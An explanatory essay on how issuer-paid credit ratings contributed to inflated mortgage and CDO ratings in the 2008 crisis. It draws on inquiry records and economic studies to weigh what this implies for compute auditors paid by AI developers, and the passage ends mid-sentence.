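# Issuer-paid credit ratings in the 2008 crisis and what they imply for compute auditors paid by AI developers

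## Who pays for a credit rating, and who would pay for a compute audit

A credit rating is a published opinion about how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Companies, governments and specially created funds borrow by selling bonds, and a rating agency gives each bond a letter grade that investors can use in place of their own analysis. Three American firms, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, dominate the business. Before the 2008 financial crisis, they gave their top grade, AAA, to huge quantities of securities backed by American home loans, and from July 2007 they downgraded those securities in bulk. The firms selling the securities had picked the agencies and paid for the grades. This arrangement is called issuer-pays, and in a common account of the crisis it is the reason the grades were so generous.

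A similar choice is coming up in AI policy. Several laws apply to an AI model only if its training used more than a set amount of computation, and the company that trained the model calculates how much it used. If outsiders are to check that figure, someone has to hire and pay them, and the developer is the obvious candidate.

### From home loans to AAA bonds

The S&P and Fitch scales run from AAA down through AA, A and BBB to D, for a borrower already in default. Moody's writes its grades slightly differently, such as Aaa and Baa1. Anything rated BBB- or higher counts as investment grade, and anything lower is speculative, or junk. S&P and Fitch grade the probability of default, while Moody's grades expected loss, which is the probability of default multiplied by the average share of their money that investors lose in a default. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit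 Ratings and the Financial Crisis* (2010), a preliminary staff report for the official US inquiry, the benchmark expected loss over five years on a bond that Moody's rates Aaa is under 0.0016%, or $16 on a $1 million bond. On a Baa1 bond of the same size, which is still investment grade, it can be as much as $6,050.

Ordinary home loans are far riskier than AAA bonds, so they have to be restructured to produce bonds with that rating. A lender sells thousands of loans to a separate legal entity, which pays for them by selling bonds called mortgage-backed securities. The homeowners' monthly payments then go to the bondholders. The entity sells the bonds in slices called tranches, each with its own place in the queue for repayment and its own rating.

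Suppose the pool holds $100 million of loans and has three tranches: a senior one of $80 million, a mezzanine (middle) one of $15 million and an equity one of $5 million at the bottom. Money coming in goes to the senior holders first. Losses start at the other end. Ignoring interest, this is what happens when 5% of the pool goes bad, and then when 25% does:

| Tranche | Size | Pool loses 5% | Pool loses 25% |
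|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | $80m | no loss | loses $5m (6.25%) |
| Mezzanine | $15m | no loss | loses all $15m |
| Equity | $5m | loses all $5m | loses all $5m |

In the first case, the equity holders lose everything and the holders above them lose nothing. In the second, the two lower tranches absorb $20 million and the senior holders lose the other $5 million. So whether the senior tranche deserves its AAA rating depends on how likely the second case is. If a 25% loss were the only outcome that could hurt the tranche, it would meet Moody's benchmark only if the chance of that loss within five years were less than about 1 in 3,900.

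Nobody can observe a probability like that, so agencies estimated it. Moody's started from features of the loans, such as the borrower's credit score and the loan's size relative to the house's value. In one hypothetical pool, raising the average loan-to-value ratio by ten points increased the expected loss from 2.96% to 4.76%. Analysts adjusted the estimate up or down according to their view of the lender, and a committee voted on the final grades. A model that Moody's adopted in 2003 for loans outside the subprime market ran each loan through 1,250 simulated economies, in which house prices rose by about 4% a year on average. None of this is improper, but it leaves many points at which a slightly more favorable assumption produces a better grade.

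The senior tranches sold easily, but the middle ones were often hard to sell. According to *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report, bankers solved this problem by buying the BBB and A tranches of many deals, pooling them, and slicing the pool into new tranches. The result was a collateralised debt obligation, or CDO. In the staff report's typical example of a CDO built from BBB tranches, 76% of the new bonds were rated AAA.

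The staff report uses two $1 bonds, each with a 50% chance of defaulting, to explain how a pool of BBB bonds can be turned into mostly AAA securities. An issuer pools the two bonds and sells a senior claim that pays $1 unless both default and a junior claim that pays $1 only if neither does. If the defaults are independent, the senior claim fails 25% of the time and the junior claim 75% of the time, so the senior claim is safer than either original bond. But if the bonds always default together, each claim fails 50% of the time, and pooling hasn't made either one safer.

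Mortgage tranches turned out to be much nearer the second case than the agencies had assumed. The BBB slices were also thin. In the staff report's typical mortgage deal, they make up 3% of the pool and have a 2% cushion beneath them, so a 5% loss wipes them out. If house prices fall across the country and every pool loses 5%, a CDO made up of these slices has nothing left for any of its investors, including AAA holders. Between 2000 and 2007, Moody's alone rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage-backed securities and $736 billion of CDOs.

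### Why the issuer came to pay

John Moody published the first bond ratings in 1909, in a book about American railroads, and for about sixty years agencies made money by selling such books and subscriptions to investors. The business was small. *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* (Smith and Wright, 2021) cites an earlier study's finding that Moody's never had more than four staff between 1920 and 1935. On 1 October 1970, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Moody's would charge for corporate ratings, and over the following years the industry moved to billing the companies whose bonds it rated.

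Part of the reason was that a rating is only a few letters long, so subscribers could easily pass it on to others. Bush (2022), in *Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies*, mentions photocopied ratings as an example. Investors can also free-ride on the market price, which moves when paying subscribers act on what they know. Cole and Cooley (2023), in *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, model both investor-pays and issuer-pays, and conclude that investor-pays is efficient if agencies can overcome this free-riding but leads to under-provision if they can't. An issuer, by contrast, wants the whole market to see the rating, and will pay for that as long as better-informed buyers pay more for its bonds.

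The other attraction of issuer payment was access to private information. Agencies paid by subscribers worked from the same public documents as everyone else, and Bush notes that before 1970 their ratings did no better than other measures of credit risk. An issuer that hires an agency can give it information that investors never see. This mattered a great deal for mortgage securities, because bond buyers generally could not get data on the individual loans.

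Because issuers paid, the agencies could afford large staffs. By 1995 S&P had 800 analysts and Moody's had 560. By 2011, issuers had paid for 99% of outstanding ratings from agencies registered with the US securities regulator. There were good reasons for the switch to issuer payment, and anyone who wants to reverse it has to explain how investors would be brought to pay for ratings they can get free.

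When issuers pay for ratings, an issuer that dislikes one agency's likely grade can take its business to another. Agencies know about this practice, called rating shopping, and Lynch (2009) argues in *Deeply and Persistently Conflicted* that it gives them a standing reason to over-rate. The agencies traditionally answered that their ratings are worth nothing unless investors trust them, so selling generous grades would be bad business. Lynch doubts that reputation is a strong enough check. The economic historian Richard Sylla, whose work Smith and Wright discuss, considers the focus on conflicts of interest too cynical about what the agencies' analysts contribute.

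### Rules that made AAA worth having

Issuers would want high ratings even without regulation, because they can pay lower interest on bonds that look safer. Regulators made high ratings even more valuable. In 1931 the federal office that supervises national banks let them carry publicly traded bonds at book value only if the bonds were rated BBB or better. In 1951 insurance regulators began requiring insurers to hold more capital against lower-rated bonds. Later rules largely limited money market funds to securities with the top two short-term ratings, and from 1989 pension funds could buy asset-backed securities rated A or higher.

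The rule that most directly affected mortgage securities came in 2001, when US bank regulators tied the capital a bank must hold against such a security to its rating. A BBB security required five times as much capital as an AAA or AA one, and a BB security ten times as much. Besides spreading risk, a CDO turned BBB bonds into mostly AAA ones, which a bank could hold with a fifth of the capital.

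The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had itself written credit ratings into a 1975 rule on how much capital stockbroking firms must keep. Smith and Wright used archival records to trace how the ratings got there. At least fifty such firms had failed between 1968 and 1970, and the SEC wanted firms to hold enough capital to protect their customers. Its draft of late 1972 did not mention rating agencies. Firms close to the New York Stock Exchange, which already had a ratings-based rule, proposed using ratings during the public consultation. SEC officials argued about whether the commission should endorse grades from agencies that issuers paid, but it eventually went ahead. Regulators had therefore discussed the conflict of interest within a few years of the switch to issuer-paid ratings, decades before the 2008 crisis.

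The SEC accepted ratings only from "nationally recognized" agencies, to stop brokers from relying on a new agency that would give them the ratings they wanted. Before the crisis, the SEC had given this status to ten of roughly 150 rating agencies. Sylla treats the restriction as a minor detail, but the law professor Frank Partnoy thinks it was decisive, because agencies were now selling a kind of licence that was worth buying whether or not the rating contained any information.

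Well before the mortgage boom, *The credit rating industry* (Cantor and Packer, 1994) found that ratings ranked bonds accurately by risk, but that the same letter grade meant different things at different agencies and at different times. It also found that regulations did not adjust for the differences between agencies. A lenient agency's AAA therefore earned a bank the same capital relief as a strict agency's, which created an incentive to shop for lenient ratings.

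### Training compute, and who would check it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of the NVIDIA A100, a chip that AI developers have used widely, which can do 312 trillion of these operations per second. At that rate, one A100 would do about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week, so 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000 chips running for a week, and 10^26 would take 530,000. Chips run below their advertised speed in real training, which is one of several reasons why the total is partly a matter of judgement.

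Lawmakers use training compute to decide which models to regulate. Heim and Koessler defend this because compute roughly tracks a model's capabilities, is easy to calculate, and is known before release. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the European Commission and take on further safety duties. California, New York and Illinois set the threshold at 10^26. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the three states' definitions as materially identical, with heavier duties for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Few models exceed the states' threshold now, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200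 by 2030, so many developers should be near it in the next few years.

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found that the EU, the UK and a US federal order that has since lapsed all relied on compute figures reported by developers, with no independent technical way to confirm them. Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that there was also no standard method for measuring compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for designing a standard, partly to leave less room for strategic gaming.

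A compute auditor is a proposed outside party that would check and certify a developer's training-compute figure. No established profession does this work, and the nearest proposals are broader. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) outlines a profession of independent auditors for the safety and security practices of leading AI companies, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) discusses private bodies that would assess developers. Both borrow safeguards from financial auditing, such as keeping people with a financial stake in a company away from its audit and limiting what else an auditor may sell to the company. The ordinary fee a developer pays to an auditor it has chosen is a different financial tie, and it is the kind that rating agencies had to issuers.

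If that tie caused trouble in compute auditing, the error would probably be an undercount, because a developer near a threshold may want a low number, whereas a mortgage issuer wanted a high grade. A company at ten times the limit gains nothing from a total a few percent lower. But if a defensible choice about what to count moved a company from 1.05 × 10^26 to 0.98 × 10^26, it might escape a set of legal duties, and an auditor hoping for next year's contract might not contest that choice very hard.

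How worrying this is depends on why the ratings were wrong, which we can't tell from the losses alone. A rating is a forecast, and an honest forecast can be wrong. An agency that sincerely believed house prices would keep rising could have given the same AAA ratings without any pressure from issuers.

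## What the rating agencies' internal records and testimony show

After the downgrades, American investigators obtained a great deal of the agencies' internal correspondence. The SEC examined Moody's, S&P and Fitch for ten months and announced in July 2008 that it had found shortcomings in the rating process at all three. The fullest record is the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011). The Subcommittee reviewed hundreds of thousands of documents from Moody's, S&P and the banks that used them, and conducted nearly two dozen interviews with current and former employees.

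The evidence that banks pushed for better ratings, and sometimes got them, is very strong. It's much harder to tell from these papers how many ratings would have been lower if someone else had paid for them.

### How a deal got its rating

An investment bank putting together a mortgage deal first sent the agency data on the loans and a proposed set of tranches. An analyst ran the loans through a model to estimate how large a cushion the top tranche needed beneath it. With a 30% cushion, 70% of the deal could be AAA. On a $1 billion deal, each percentage point the agency cut from the cushion gave the bank another $10 million of AAA bonds to sell. Analysts and bankers often negotiated over how a feature of the deal would affect its ratings. The analyst then sent a recommendation to the rating committee, and the bank could appeal the committee's decision.

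According to the Senate Subcommittee, S&P generally charged $40,000 to $135,000 to rate a mortgage-backed security and $30,000 to $750,000 to rate a CDO, plus $5,000 to $50,000 for monitoring. The SEC's examiners noted that an agency typically earned its fee only if it issued the rating, though it sometimes got a break-up fee. An agency with strict standards could therefore do weeks of analysis for little or no money. In 2004, six S&P analysts worked through a Japanese holiday week on a deal for Mizuho, but S&P lost the deal to Moody's because S&P had asked for a cushion at least 10% larger. One of the staff wrote that they needed to deal with the problem before the next such deal.

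S&P's revenue from rating mortgage-backed securities and related CDOs rose from $64 million in 2002 to $265 million in 2006. By 2007, structured securities of all kinds brought in 49% of its ratings revenue.

Most deals carried ratings from more than one agency, so the agencies' market shares added up to far more than 100%. The Moody's team that rated CDOs had a 96% share in 2003, against a target of 95%, and S&P's share of mortgage-backed securities was often 92% or more. With more than one agency on a deal, a bank could easily punish a strict one by dropping it and keeping the others. In 2006, when a UBS banker heard that S&P was planning a tougher method, he warned that it might force his bank to do "moodyfitch only" CDOs.

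### Market share, pay and analysts who objected

Eric Kolchinsky, who managed the Moody's business that rated subprime CDOs, testified that senior management periodically emailed managing directors their departments' market shares. If a department's share fell by even a few points, its managing director had to explain the missed deals, and Kolchinsky said everyone understood that managers could lose their jobs over lost market share. The managers earned roughly $385,000 to $460,000 in 2007, before stock options. That October, when Moody's was downgrading CDOs every day, managers were asked by email why their share of deals had slipped to 94% from above 98%.

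Analysts who objected too much could lose their clients. Richard Michalek, a lawyer who worked on CDO ratings at Moody's, told the Senate Subcommittee that Credit Suisse First Boston and then Merrill Lynch had asked for someone else on their future deals. Goldman Sachs later did the same, while praising how thorough he was. His manager at the time confirmed his account. Michalek also described a meeting with Brian Clarkson, who ran structured ratings and later became Moody's president. Clarkson told him about firing another analyst after banks complained, then asked why he shouldn't fire Michalek too.

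Yuri Yoshizawa, who ran the group that rated CDOs, agreed that banks asked her to remove analysts and that she sometimes did so. She said she was protecting the analysts from abusive bankers. When senators asked if she had ever barred the banker instead, she couldn't recall doing so.

Even without threats, analysts had little time to object. Moody's had seven lawyers for 40 to 60 CDOs in 1999, or around seven deals each, and about twelve for more than 600 in 2006, or around fifty each. At S&P, a manager calculated in 2004 that the mortgage group would be short of staff even if everyone worked 60 hours a week. Banks took advantage of this shortage of time. Michalek complained in 2006 that when Moody's accepted a quick fix "for this deal only", Credit Suisse asked for the same fix on the next deal.

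Issuer payment may not have caused the understaffing. Frank Raiter, who ran S&P's mortgage ratings until 2005, thought management refused to pay for a better model because S&P already rated nearly every deal, so a better model wouldn't have brought in more money. That sounds like complacency, which a dominant firm could fall into whoever was paying. In *Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter* (2010), he put the lack of SEC oversight first on his list of causes.

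Jerome Fons, a former managing director at Moody's, testified to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform in October 2008 (*Credit Rating Agencies and the Financial Crisis*, 2009). He put a large part of the blame on rating shopping and the conflict of interest in issuer-pays. But he also said that Moody's had been the most difficult firm on Wall Street to deal with as late as the mid-1990s, long after it began charging issuers. Other former employees dated the change to around 2000 and associated it with Clarkson's rise. Moody's also became a separate public company in 2000, with its own share price, as the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission staff recorded. Issuers had been paying for thirty years by then, so their payments can't fully explain the change.

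Moody's chief credit officer raised another worry in an October 2007 memorandum. He wrote that agencies should compete mainly on the quality of their ratings, but that quality was turning out to matter less than price or service. He also wrote that issuers wanted high ratings and that investors didn't want downgrades of bonds they already held. If he was right about investors, having them pay for ratings in place of issuers would replace pressure for high ratings with pressure against downgrades.

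### The Vertical deal

On 30 March 2007, an S&P analyst complained about a UBS banker who wanted to close a CDO called Vertical ABS CDO 2007-1 in ten days. The banker had just refused, for the third time, to model the deal's cash flows as S&P's criteria and the deal's legal terms required. A few days later, a senior director at S&P wrote that there was no reason to put up with this and that the deals were "likely not to perform."

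The analysts carried on anyway. One of them reported that a tranche meant to get a BBB rating was failing S&P's test by one basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point), even before they applied any stress scenarios. A colleague had tried many ways to make it pass. After another day's work, the analyst wrote that they had found a mistake in how the model divided cash among the tranches. The mistake had made the test harsher than necessary, and the deal passed once they fixed it.

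On 10 April, S&P rated eight of the nine tranches investment grade, including three at AAA. In October, Moody's cut all but one of the deal's securities to junk. The CDO went into liquidation in 2008, and S&P eventually lowered its rating on every tranche to D.

The Senate Subcommittee presents this as a case of analysts straining to please a client who wouldn't even cooperate. That seems a fair description of their effort. But nothing in the published emails suggests that the mistake wasn't real, and analysts should fix real mistakes. The timing of their search is more worrying, because analysts who look for errors only in the deals that fail will correct the errors that make ratings too low and never find the ones that make ratings too high. Ratings would then drift upward even if every correction was right.

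Other concessions are harder to excuse. In February 2007, a Chase banker complained that Moody's was going to rate a deal three notches (steps on the rating scale) below another agency's rating. A Moody's manager wrote back that an analyst was looking into changes to his method "that should be a benefit to you folks".

One exchange also reflects rather well on Moody's. In June 2007 it asked Merrill Lynch for a higher fee than usual on a complicated CDO called Belden Point. Merrill agreed, on the assumption that the two sides would try to find "some middle ground with respect to the ratings". Moody's replied in writing that its analysis should be independent of any discussion of fees.

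### New models that arrived late

The model matters much more than any single deal because it affects every deal. S&P's CDO model, the Evaluator, simulated a pool of assets 100,000 times to estimate how many would default together. S&P seemed ready to introduce an improved version, Evaluator 3 (E3), in the summer of 2005, but then took more than a year to do so.

S&P had to decide what to do about the CDOs it had already rated, because running them through the better model, E3, might show that some of the ratings were wrong. In June 2005, the head of the CDO group wrote that S&P didn't have the staff or the models to retest them all, and that not everyone thought retesting would be responsible towards the market even if S&P could do it. Meanwhile, the banks had deals to sell, and in November a Morgan Stanley banker complained that his business was on hold until S&P decided. In February 2006,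 a Citigroup banker wrote that he was happy to comply with E3 if his deal passed, but would ask for an exception if it failed.

In May 2006, S&P circulated a draft policy under which it would run most of the old deals through E3, its new model, and a special committee would review any rating that moved by more than three notches. The draft also allowed for continued use of the old model. The Subcommittee couldn't establish whether S&P ever screened the old deals this way. In March 2007, a senior executive was still asking why the new criteria hadn't affected any existing ratings. The mass downgrades began four months later.

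S&P's model for mortgage-backed securities was similarly delayed. Frank Parisi, a research director at S&P, wrote in March 2005 that the company could have released a new version months earlier if it hadn't had to "massage the sub-prime and Alt-A numbers to preserve market share". (Alt-A loans required little or no proof of income.) Of all the messages the Subcommittee published, this one comes closest to a direct statement that commercial considerations changed the numbers in a model. It's one man's account, but his job was mortgage research. A month later he warned that changing criteria to win deals was putting the whole S&P franchise at risk.

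In July 2006, S&P tightened its subprime model and began requiring 40% more protection for investment-grade tranches. Moody's made a similar increase of about 30%. Both companies applied the new standards only to new deals. They told the Subcommittee that borrowers' payment records were a better guide to old deals than a rerun of the model. That argument has some merit, but many of the loans were less than a year old and had hardly any payment record. In interviews, several S&P managers and analysts gave different reasons, citing a shortage of staff and fear of disrupting the market.

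S&P later conceded part of this. In February 2015 it agreed to pay $1.375 billion to settle a civil fraud case brought by the Justice Department and a group of states. In the accompanying statement of facts, S&P acknowledged that its decisions on testing and introducing updates to the CDO model had depended partly on how they would affect its business with issuers. Moody's settled for about $864 million in January 2017 and acknowledged that it had used a more lenient standard for some securities than the one it had published. These acknowledgments are stronger evidence than an angry email because the companies agreed to them with legal advice, though companies settle for many reasons and no court ruled on the facts.

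### The agencies' defence

The chief executives' main defence was that hardly anyone saw the collapse coming. *Rating agencies "sold their souls"*, a Risk.net report on the 2008 House hearing, quotes S&P's Deven Sharma saying this of homeowners, regulators and investors as well as the agencies. The pattern of downgrades gives him some support. The Senate Subcommittee published figures on how many of the securities originally rated AAA had fallen to junk by February 2010:

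| Year of issue | Backed by subprime loans | Backed by prime fixed-rate loans |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 11% | 3% |
| 2005 | 53% | 39% |
| 2006 | 93% | 81% |
| 2007 | 91% | 92% |

The best-known figure in the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report comes from its case study of Moody's, which eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. This figure is limited evidence about the effect of issuer payment, because issuers also paid for the 2004 ratings, and the subprime failure rate was eight times higher for the 2006 ones. Much of the difference must come from worse lending and from house prices, which peaked in 2006. Even securities backed by loans to good borrowers did terribly. This doesn't excuse the agencies, since they could have asked for much bigger cushions against losses as lending got worse.

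The Subcommittee counters Sharma by quoting S&P employees who were alarmed well before the downgrades. In October 2006 one director predicted that things would get "mighty ugly next year". But several of these employees worked in a group that evaluated the companies collecting mortgage payments, and didn't rate the bonds. Someone could also know that lenders were behaving recklessly without expecting house prices to fall nationwide. The FDIC, a US bank regulator, wrote in 2004 that such a fall was unlikely. In September 2005 S&P published a simulation of a housing decline in which only the lowest-rated deals defaulted.

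Some people with no rating fee at stake also misjudged the risk. The insurer AIG sold protection on the safest CDO tranches and, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission staff, used its own models to decide how much risk to take. It still needed a government rescue, although the immediate cause was a set of contracts that required it to post collateral after downgrades.

Some of the agencies' errors look like bad modelling. Richard Gugliada, who had run S&P's CDO group, said its model used a correlation of 40 out of 100 between defaults on mortgage securities, when with hindsight it should have been 80 or 90. In early 2006, an outside investor pointed out that E3 treated two companies in the same region as correlated if they were in different industries, but as uncorrelated if they were in the same industry. S&P staff already knew about this error, which had no obvious benefit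 to issuers, and had decided to fix it at the next update.

The agencies could also point out that a committee voted on each rating, so a banker needed to win over more than one analyst. This gave some protection against favors on a particular deal, but much less against pressure on the model or criteria that every committee used. Moody's chief credit officer admitted in 2007 that the published methods usually left committees plenty of room "to register market influence". An S&P analyst complained in 2005 that three colleagues had voted no in writing on a question of criteria, then heard that four others had voted yes, but never learned who they were or what their reasons were.

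The Subcommittee's staff chose the 100 exhibits released at its 2010 hearing from hundreds of thousands of documents, and they already knew how the deals had turned out. The most famous message, in which an S&P analyst joked that the firm would rate a deal "structured by cows", doesn't identify any rating that payment had inflated. When his examiners' report came out, Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman in 2008, similarly thought that connecting any one message to a specific problem would take more evidence, according to the finance magazine CFO.

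Bankers also tend to write angry emails when an agency is being strict. In April 2007, a SunTrust employee protested that Moody's had sharply raised its estimate of losses on a deal while the other agencies had lowered theirs. The Subcommittee rightly cites this protest as an example of pressure, but it also shows Moody's taking the strictest view of the three agencies.

Documents like these can establish that a banker complained and that an agency then changed its method, but not that the old method was right, because bankers know their own deals and some of their complaints must have been justified. The documents also don't show how common any of this was. Between 2004 and 2007, Moody's and S&P rated more than 11,000 mortgage-backed securities and CDOs, counting a deal twice if both rated it, and the emails cover a tiny fraction of them. Finding out whether the deals in the emails were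 typical requires comparing a large sample of published ratings with what the agencies' own models had produced, which economists have since done.

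## What the data on mortgage securities show about inflated ratings

We can check whether an agency gave a deal too many AAA bonds by comparing the number it gave with its own estimate of how many the deal could support. S&P's CDO model produced such an estimate. S&P set a very small probability that a AAA bond of a given maturity would default (Fitch's figure for seven years was 0.08%). The model then simulated the pool thousands of times and found the default rate that was exceeded in only that share of simulations. S&P called this the scenario default rate, and the cushion beneath the AAA bonds had to be at least that big.

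Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, compared the share of each deal rated AAA with the share that the rating agency's model supported, using 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. They didn't name the agency, but Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, identified it as S&P. On average, the model supported AAA ratings for 63.4% of a deal, but 75.5% was rated AAA. The difference, which Griffin and Tang call the adjustment, averaged 12.1 percentage points and was positive for 770 deals (84%). In a typical deal, about a sixth of the AAA bonds went beyond what the model supported.

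The adjustments were largest for the deals to which the model gave the smallest AAA shares. When the two economists sorted the deals into five equal groups by the model's AAA share, the lowest group had a model share of 42.6% and an adjustment of 26.8 points, which brought its AAA share to 69.4%. The top group had almost no adjustment and an AAA share of 85.3%.

In a $1 billion CDO with the lowest group's average figures, $426 million of the bonds could be AAA under the model, with a $574 million cushion beneath them to absorb losses. With the adjustment, $694 million would be AAA and the cushion would shrink to $306 million. So $268 million of bonds, or 39% of those rated AAA, would have that rating only because of the adjustment. If the pool then lost $400 million, ignoring interest, the cushion in the model's version would cover the whole loss. In the version investors bought, AAA holders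 would lose $94 million, or 13.5% of their money, after the cushion was used up.

This pattern is partly arithmetic, because most deals ended up about three-quarters AAA whatever was in the pool, so deals with a low AAA share under the model needed a big adjustment to get there. But the similar AAA shares are themselves worrying, because investors can learn very little about a pool from a share that hardly depends on it.

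These figures come from the 2009 working paper. The abstract of the journal version, Griffin and Tang (2012), describes the same 916 deals and also reports that deals with smaller model shares tended to get larger adjustments.

### Could the adjustments have been good judgement?

The agencies had always told investors that their committees could depart from the models. A skilled manager, insurance on the top tranche or a line of credit might make a deal safer than the model's estimate. Griffin and Tang found that such features mostly didn't go with larger adjustments. The manager's experience on its own explained about half a percent of the variation in adjustments. Insured deals got slightly larger adjustments, but deals whose assets exceeded their debts by more, which should make them safer, got smaller ones.

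S&P also required a separate analysis of each deal's cash flows to find how many defaults a tranche could survive before it missed a payment. If the committees had been relying on that analysis, deals with a larger margin of safety should have received larger adjustments. Among the 408 deals with the necessary data, those with larger margins received slightly smaller adjustments.

Deals with large upward adjustments did worse than the rest. After allowing for the type of CDO, the year of issue and several other features, ten extra points of adjustment was associated with about half a notch more downgrading by July 2009. This counts against the possibility that the committees were responding to something nobody recorded, because those deals should then have held up at least as well as the others.

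S&P's model itself seems to have been conventional. Griffin and Tang built a simple simulation, ran it with S&P's average assumptions about each pool, and got AAA shares that had a correlation of 0.82 with S&P's. Their simulation was a little stricter, with an average AAA share of 58%.

Griffin and Tang also found a discrepancy in one of the model's inputs, the default probability S&P would tolerate for each rating. Of the AAA notes from before April 2007, 91.2% met only S&P's published standard for AA. From about that month, most new deals followed the published AAA standard, but S&P's later reports still applied the looser one to older deals. Griffin and Tang searched for an announcement of the change and found none. The looser standard increased the AAA share of a deal by about 2.7 percentage points. S&P was no more lenient than its published standard for BBB ratings, and it was stricter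 for some of the junk ratings. This doesn't fit well with the theory that S&P simply gave clients whatever they wanted, although very little of a typical CDO had ratings that low.

Together, the adjustment and the looser standard come to 14.8 points. Under the model, a AAA rating required a cushion that was on average 14.4 points thicker than a BBB rating did. The paper therefore concludes that the average AAA tranche had only the protection appropriate to a BBB rating, and the journal version repeats this conclusion.

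The 2009 paper also estimates that the 916 CDOs were overvalued by $86 billion. This figure is much less reliable because the calculation reprices each AAA tranche as a whole, even though most of the tranche could have kept its rating if S&P had cut it to the size the model supported. The estimate also relies on the economists' own stricter simulation.

The adjustments also changed a great deal over time. These are the averages in percentage points, for all the CDOs and for the two largest groups:

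| Year of issue | All CDOs | CDOs of asset-backed (mostly mortgage) securities | CDOs of company loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2002 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 12.7 |
| 2003–04 | 6.2 | 0.3 | 12.9 |
| 2005 | 9.7 | 5.7 | 14.9 |
| 2006 | 12.8 | 10.1 | 15.4 |
| 2007 | 18.2 | 15.3 | 20.6 |

For mortgage CDOs, the average adjustment rose from near zero in 2003–04 to 15.3 points in 2007. Issuers paid S&P throughout, so the payment arrangement could have contributed to this rise only in combination with something that grew during the boom, such as the value of the business or the pressure on analysts' time.

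### Two departments with the same model

At S&P, one department rated new deals and dealt with the bankers, and a surveillance department monitored the deals afterwards. Both used the same model. Griffin and Tang's 2011 companion paper, *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, compares the assumptions that the two departments entered into the model. The sample is 355 CDOs for which surveillance reported within 180 days of the original rating.

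The surveillance analysts were more pessimistic. They assumed that defaults were 14.9% more likely to happen together, on average, and rated the quality of the pool about a third of a notch lower. They rated the pool at least a notch lower in 37% of deals and at least a notch higher in only 10%. In 19.7% of the CDOs, at least one AAA tranche would have failed S&P's test under their estimate of the risk, but S&P had not downgraded those tranches.

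Changes in the asset pools do not fully explain the differences. Analysts often had to rate a CDO before the manager had finished buying its assets, so they worked from a projection, and the finished pool may have been worse. But the differences remained in deals whose pools were complete or nearly complete at the time of the rating. They were also present before 2007, so the collapse of the mortgage market doesn't account for them. The surveillance analysts were also better forecasters. The more they had raised the correlation assumption, the further the AAA tranches later fell, although changes to their estimates of pool quality did not predict these falls.

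This is better evidence of bias than the adjustments are, because a bad model can't explain why two groups of analysts at the same firm got different results from it. The department that dealt with clients made the more generous assumptions. But the effect was fairly small. Surveillance raised the scenario default rate by an average of 1.6 points, from 32.5%, which would reduce the AAA share by the same amount. The study of 916 deals took its model figures from surveillance reports, so this difference between departments may account for some of its 12.1-point gap, but probably not much.

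### Ratings of the mortgage-backed securities

The mortgage-backed securities inside CDOs also had ratings. *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom* (Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery, 2010) examined deals from 2001 to 2007 backed by subprime and Alt-A loans. Riskier pools got a smaller share of high ratings, so the ratings carried useful information. But for a given level of mortgage risk, rating standards declined from the start of 2005 until mid-2007.

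Some of the rating mistakes could have been predicted when the deals were issued. Among deals with the same initial ratings, those with riskier mortgages, as judged by a simple model using only information available at the time, later had more defaults, losses and downgrades. So did deals with many low-documentation loans. An agency that made full use of that information would have demanded a bigger cushion against losses on such loans, and the pattern would have disappeared. The pattern held across the whole period, so the housing crash can't be the only reason for it.

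These results are good evidence that the agencies could have done better with the data they had, but weaker evidence about motive. An agency might ignore low documentation because strictness would lose it deals, or because nobody had updated the model. Frank Raiter's account that S&P's management wouldn't pay for a better mortgage model fits the results about as well as pressure from banks does.

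Comparing large and small issuers gives more direct evidence of a commercial motive. An agency has more to lose by offending an issuer who brings it dozens of deals a year than one who brings two. He, Qian and Strahan (2011), in *Are All Ratings Created Equal?*, found that between 2004 and 2006 tranches from large issuers sold at higher yields than similar tranches from small issuers, even among AAA-rated tranches. The large issuers' tranches also fell further in price later. The agencies seem to have been more lenient with their biggest customers, although large issuers might also have sold worse loans whose faults the agencies honestly missed.

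The higher yields mean that investors were at least somewhat suspicious of large issuers' ratings, but preliminary results from Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2011), in *Credit Ratings and Security Prices in the Subprime MBS Market*, suggest they weren't suspicious enough. After the economists controlled for many features of the loans and the deal, the remaining variation in ratings was still closely related to the prices of subprime securities, but it predicted defaults much less well. An issuer whose securities got undeservedly high ratings could therefore expect to sell them for more.

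### Rating shopping and rating catering

Ratings can end up too high even if every agency reports exactly what it believes. Suppose one agency thinks 65% of a deal should be rated AAA, another thinks 75%, and the correct share is 70%. An issuer who always uses the more generous agency gets a AAA share that is five points too high. This is pure rating shopping. In rating catering, the stricter agency sees that it's about to lose the deal and relaxes its standard to match its competitor's.

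The difference affects which remedy would work. If agencies stick to their standards, requiring issuers to disclose every agency they approached would let investors infer the missing opinions. Disclosure would do much less about catering, because there is no unfavorable opinion to disclose.

Under pure shopping, a security with two ratings should be safer than a security with one, since a missing rating suggests that the other agency wasn't impressed. Two studies tested this and came to opposite results:

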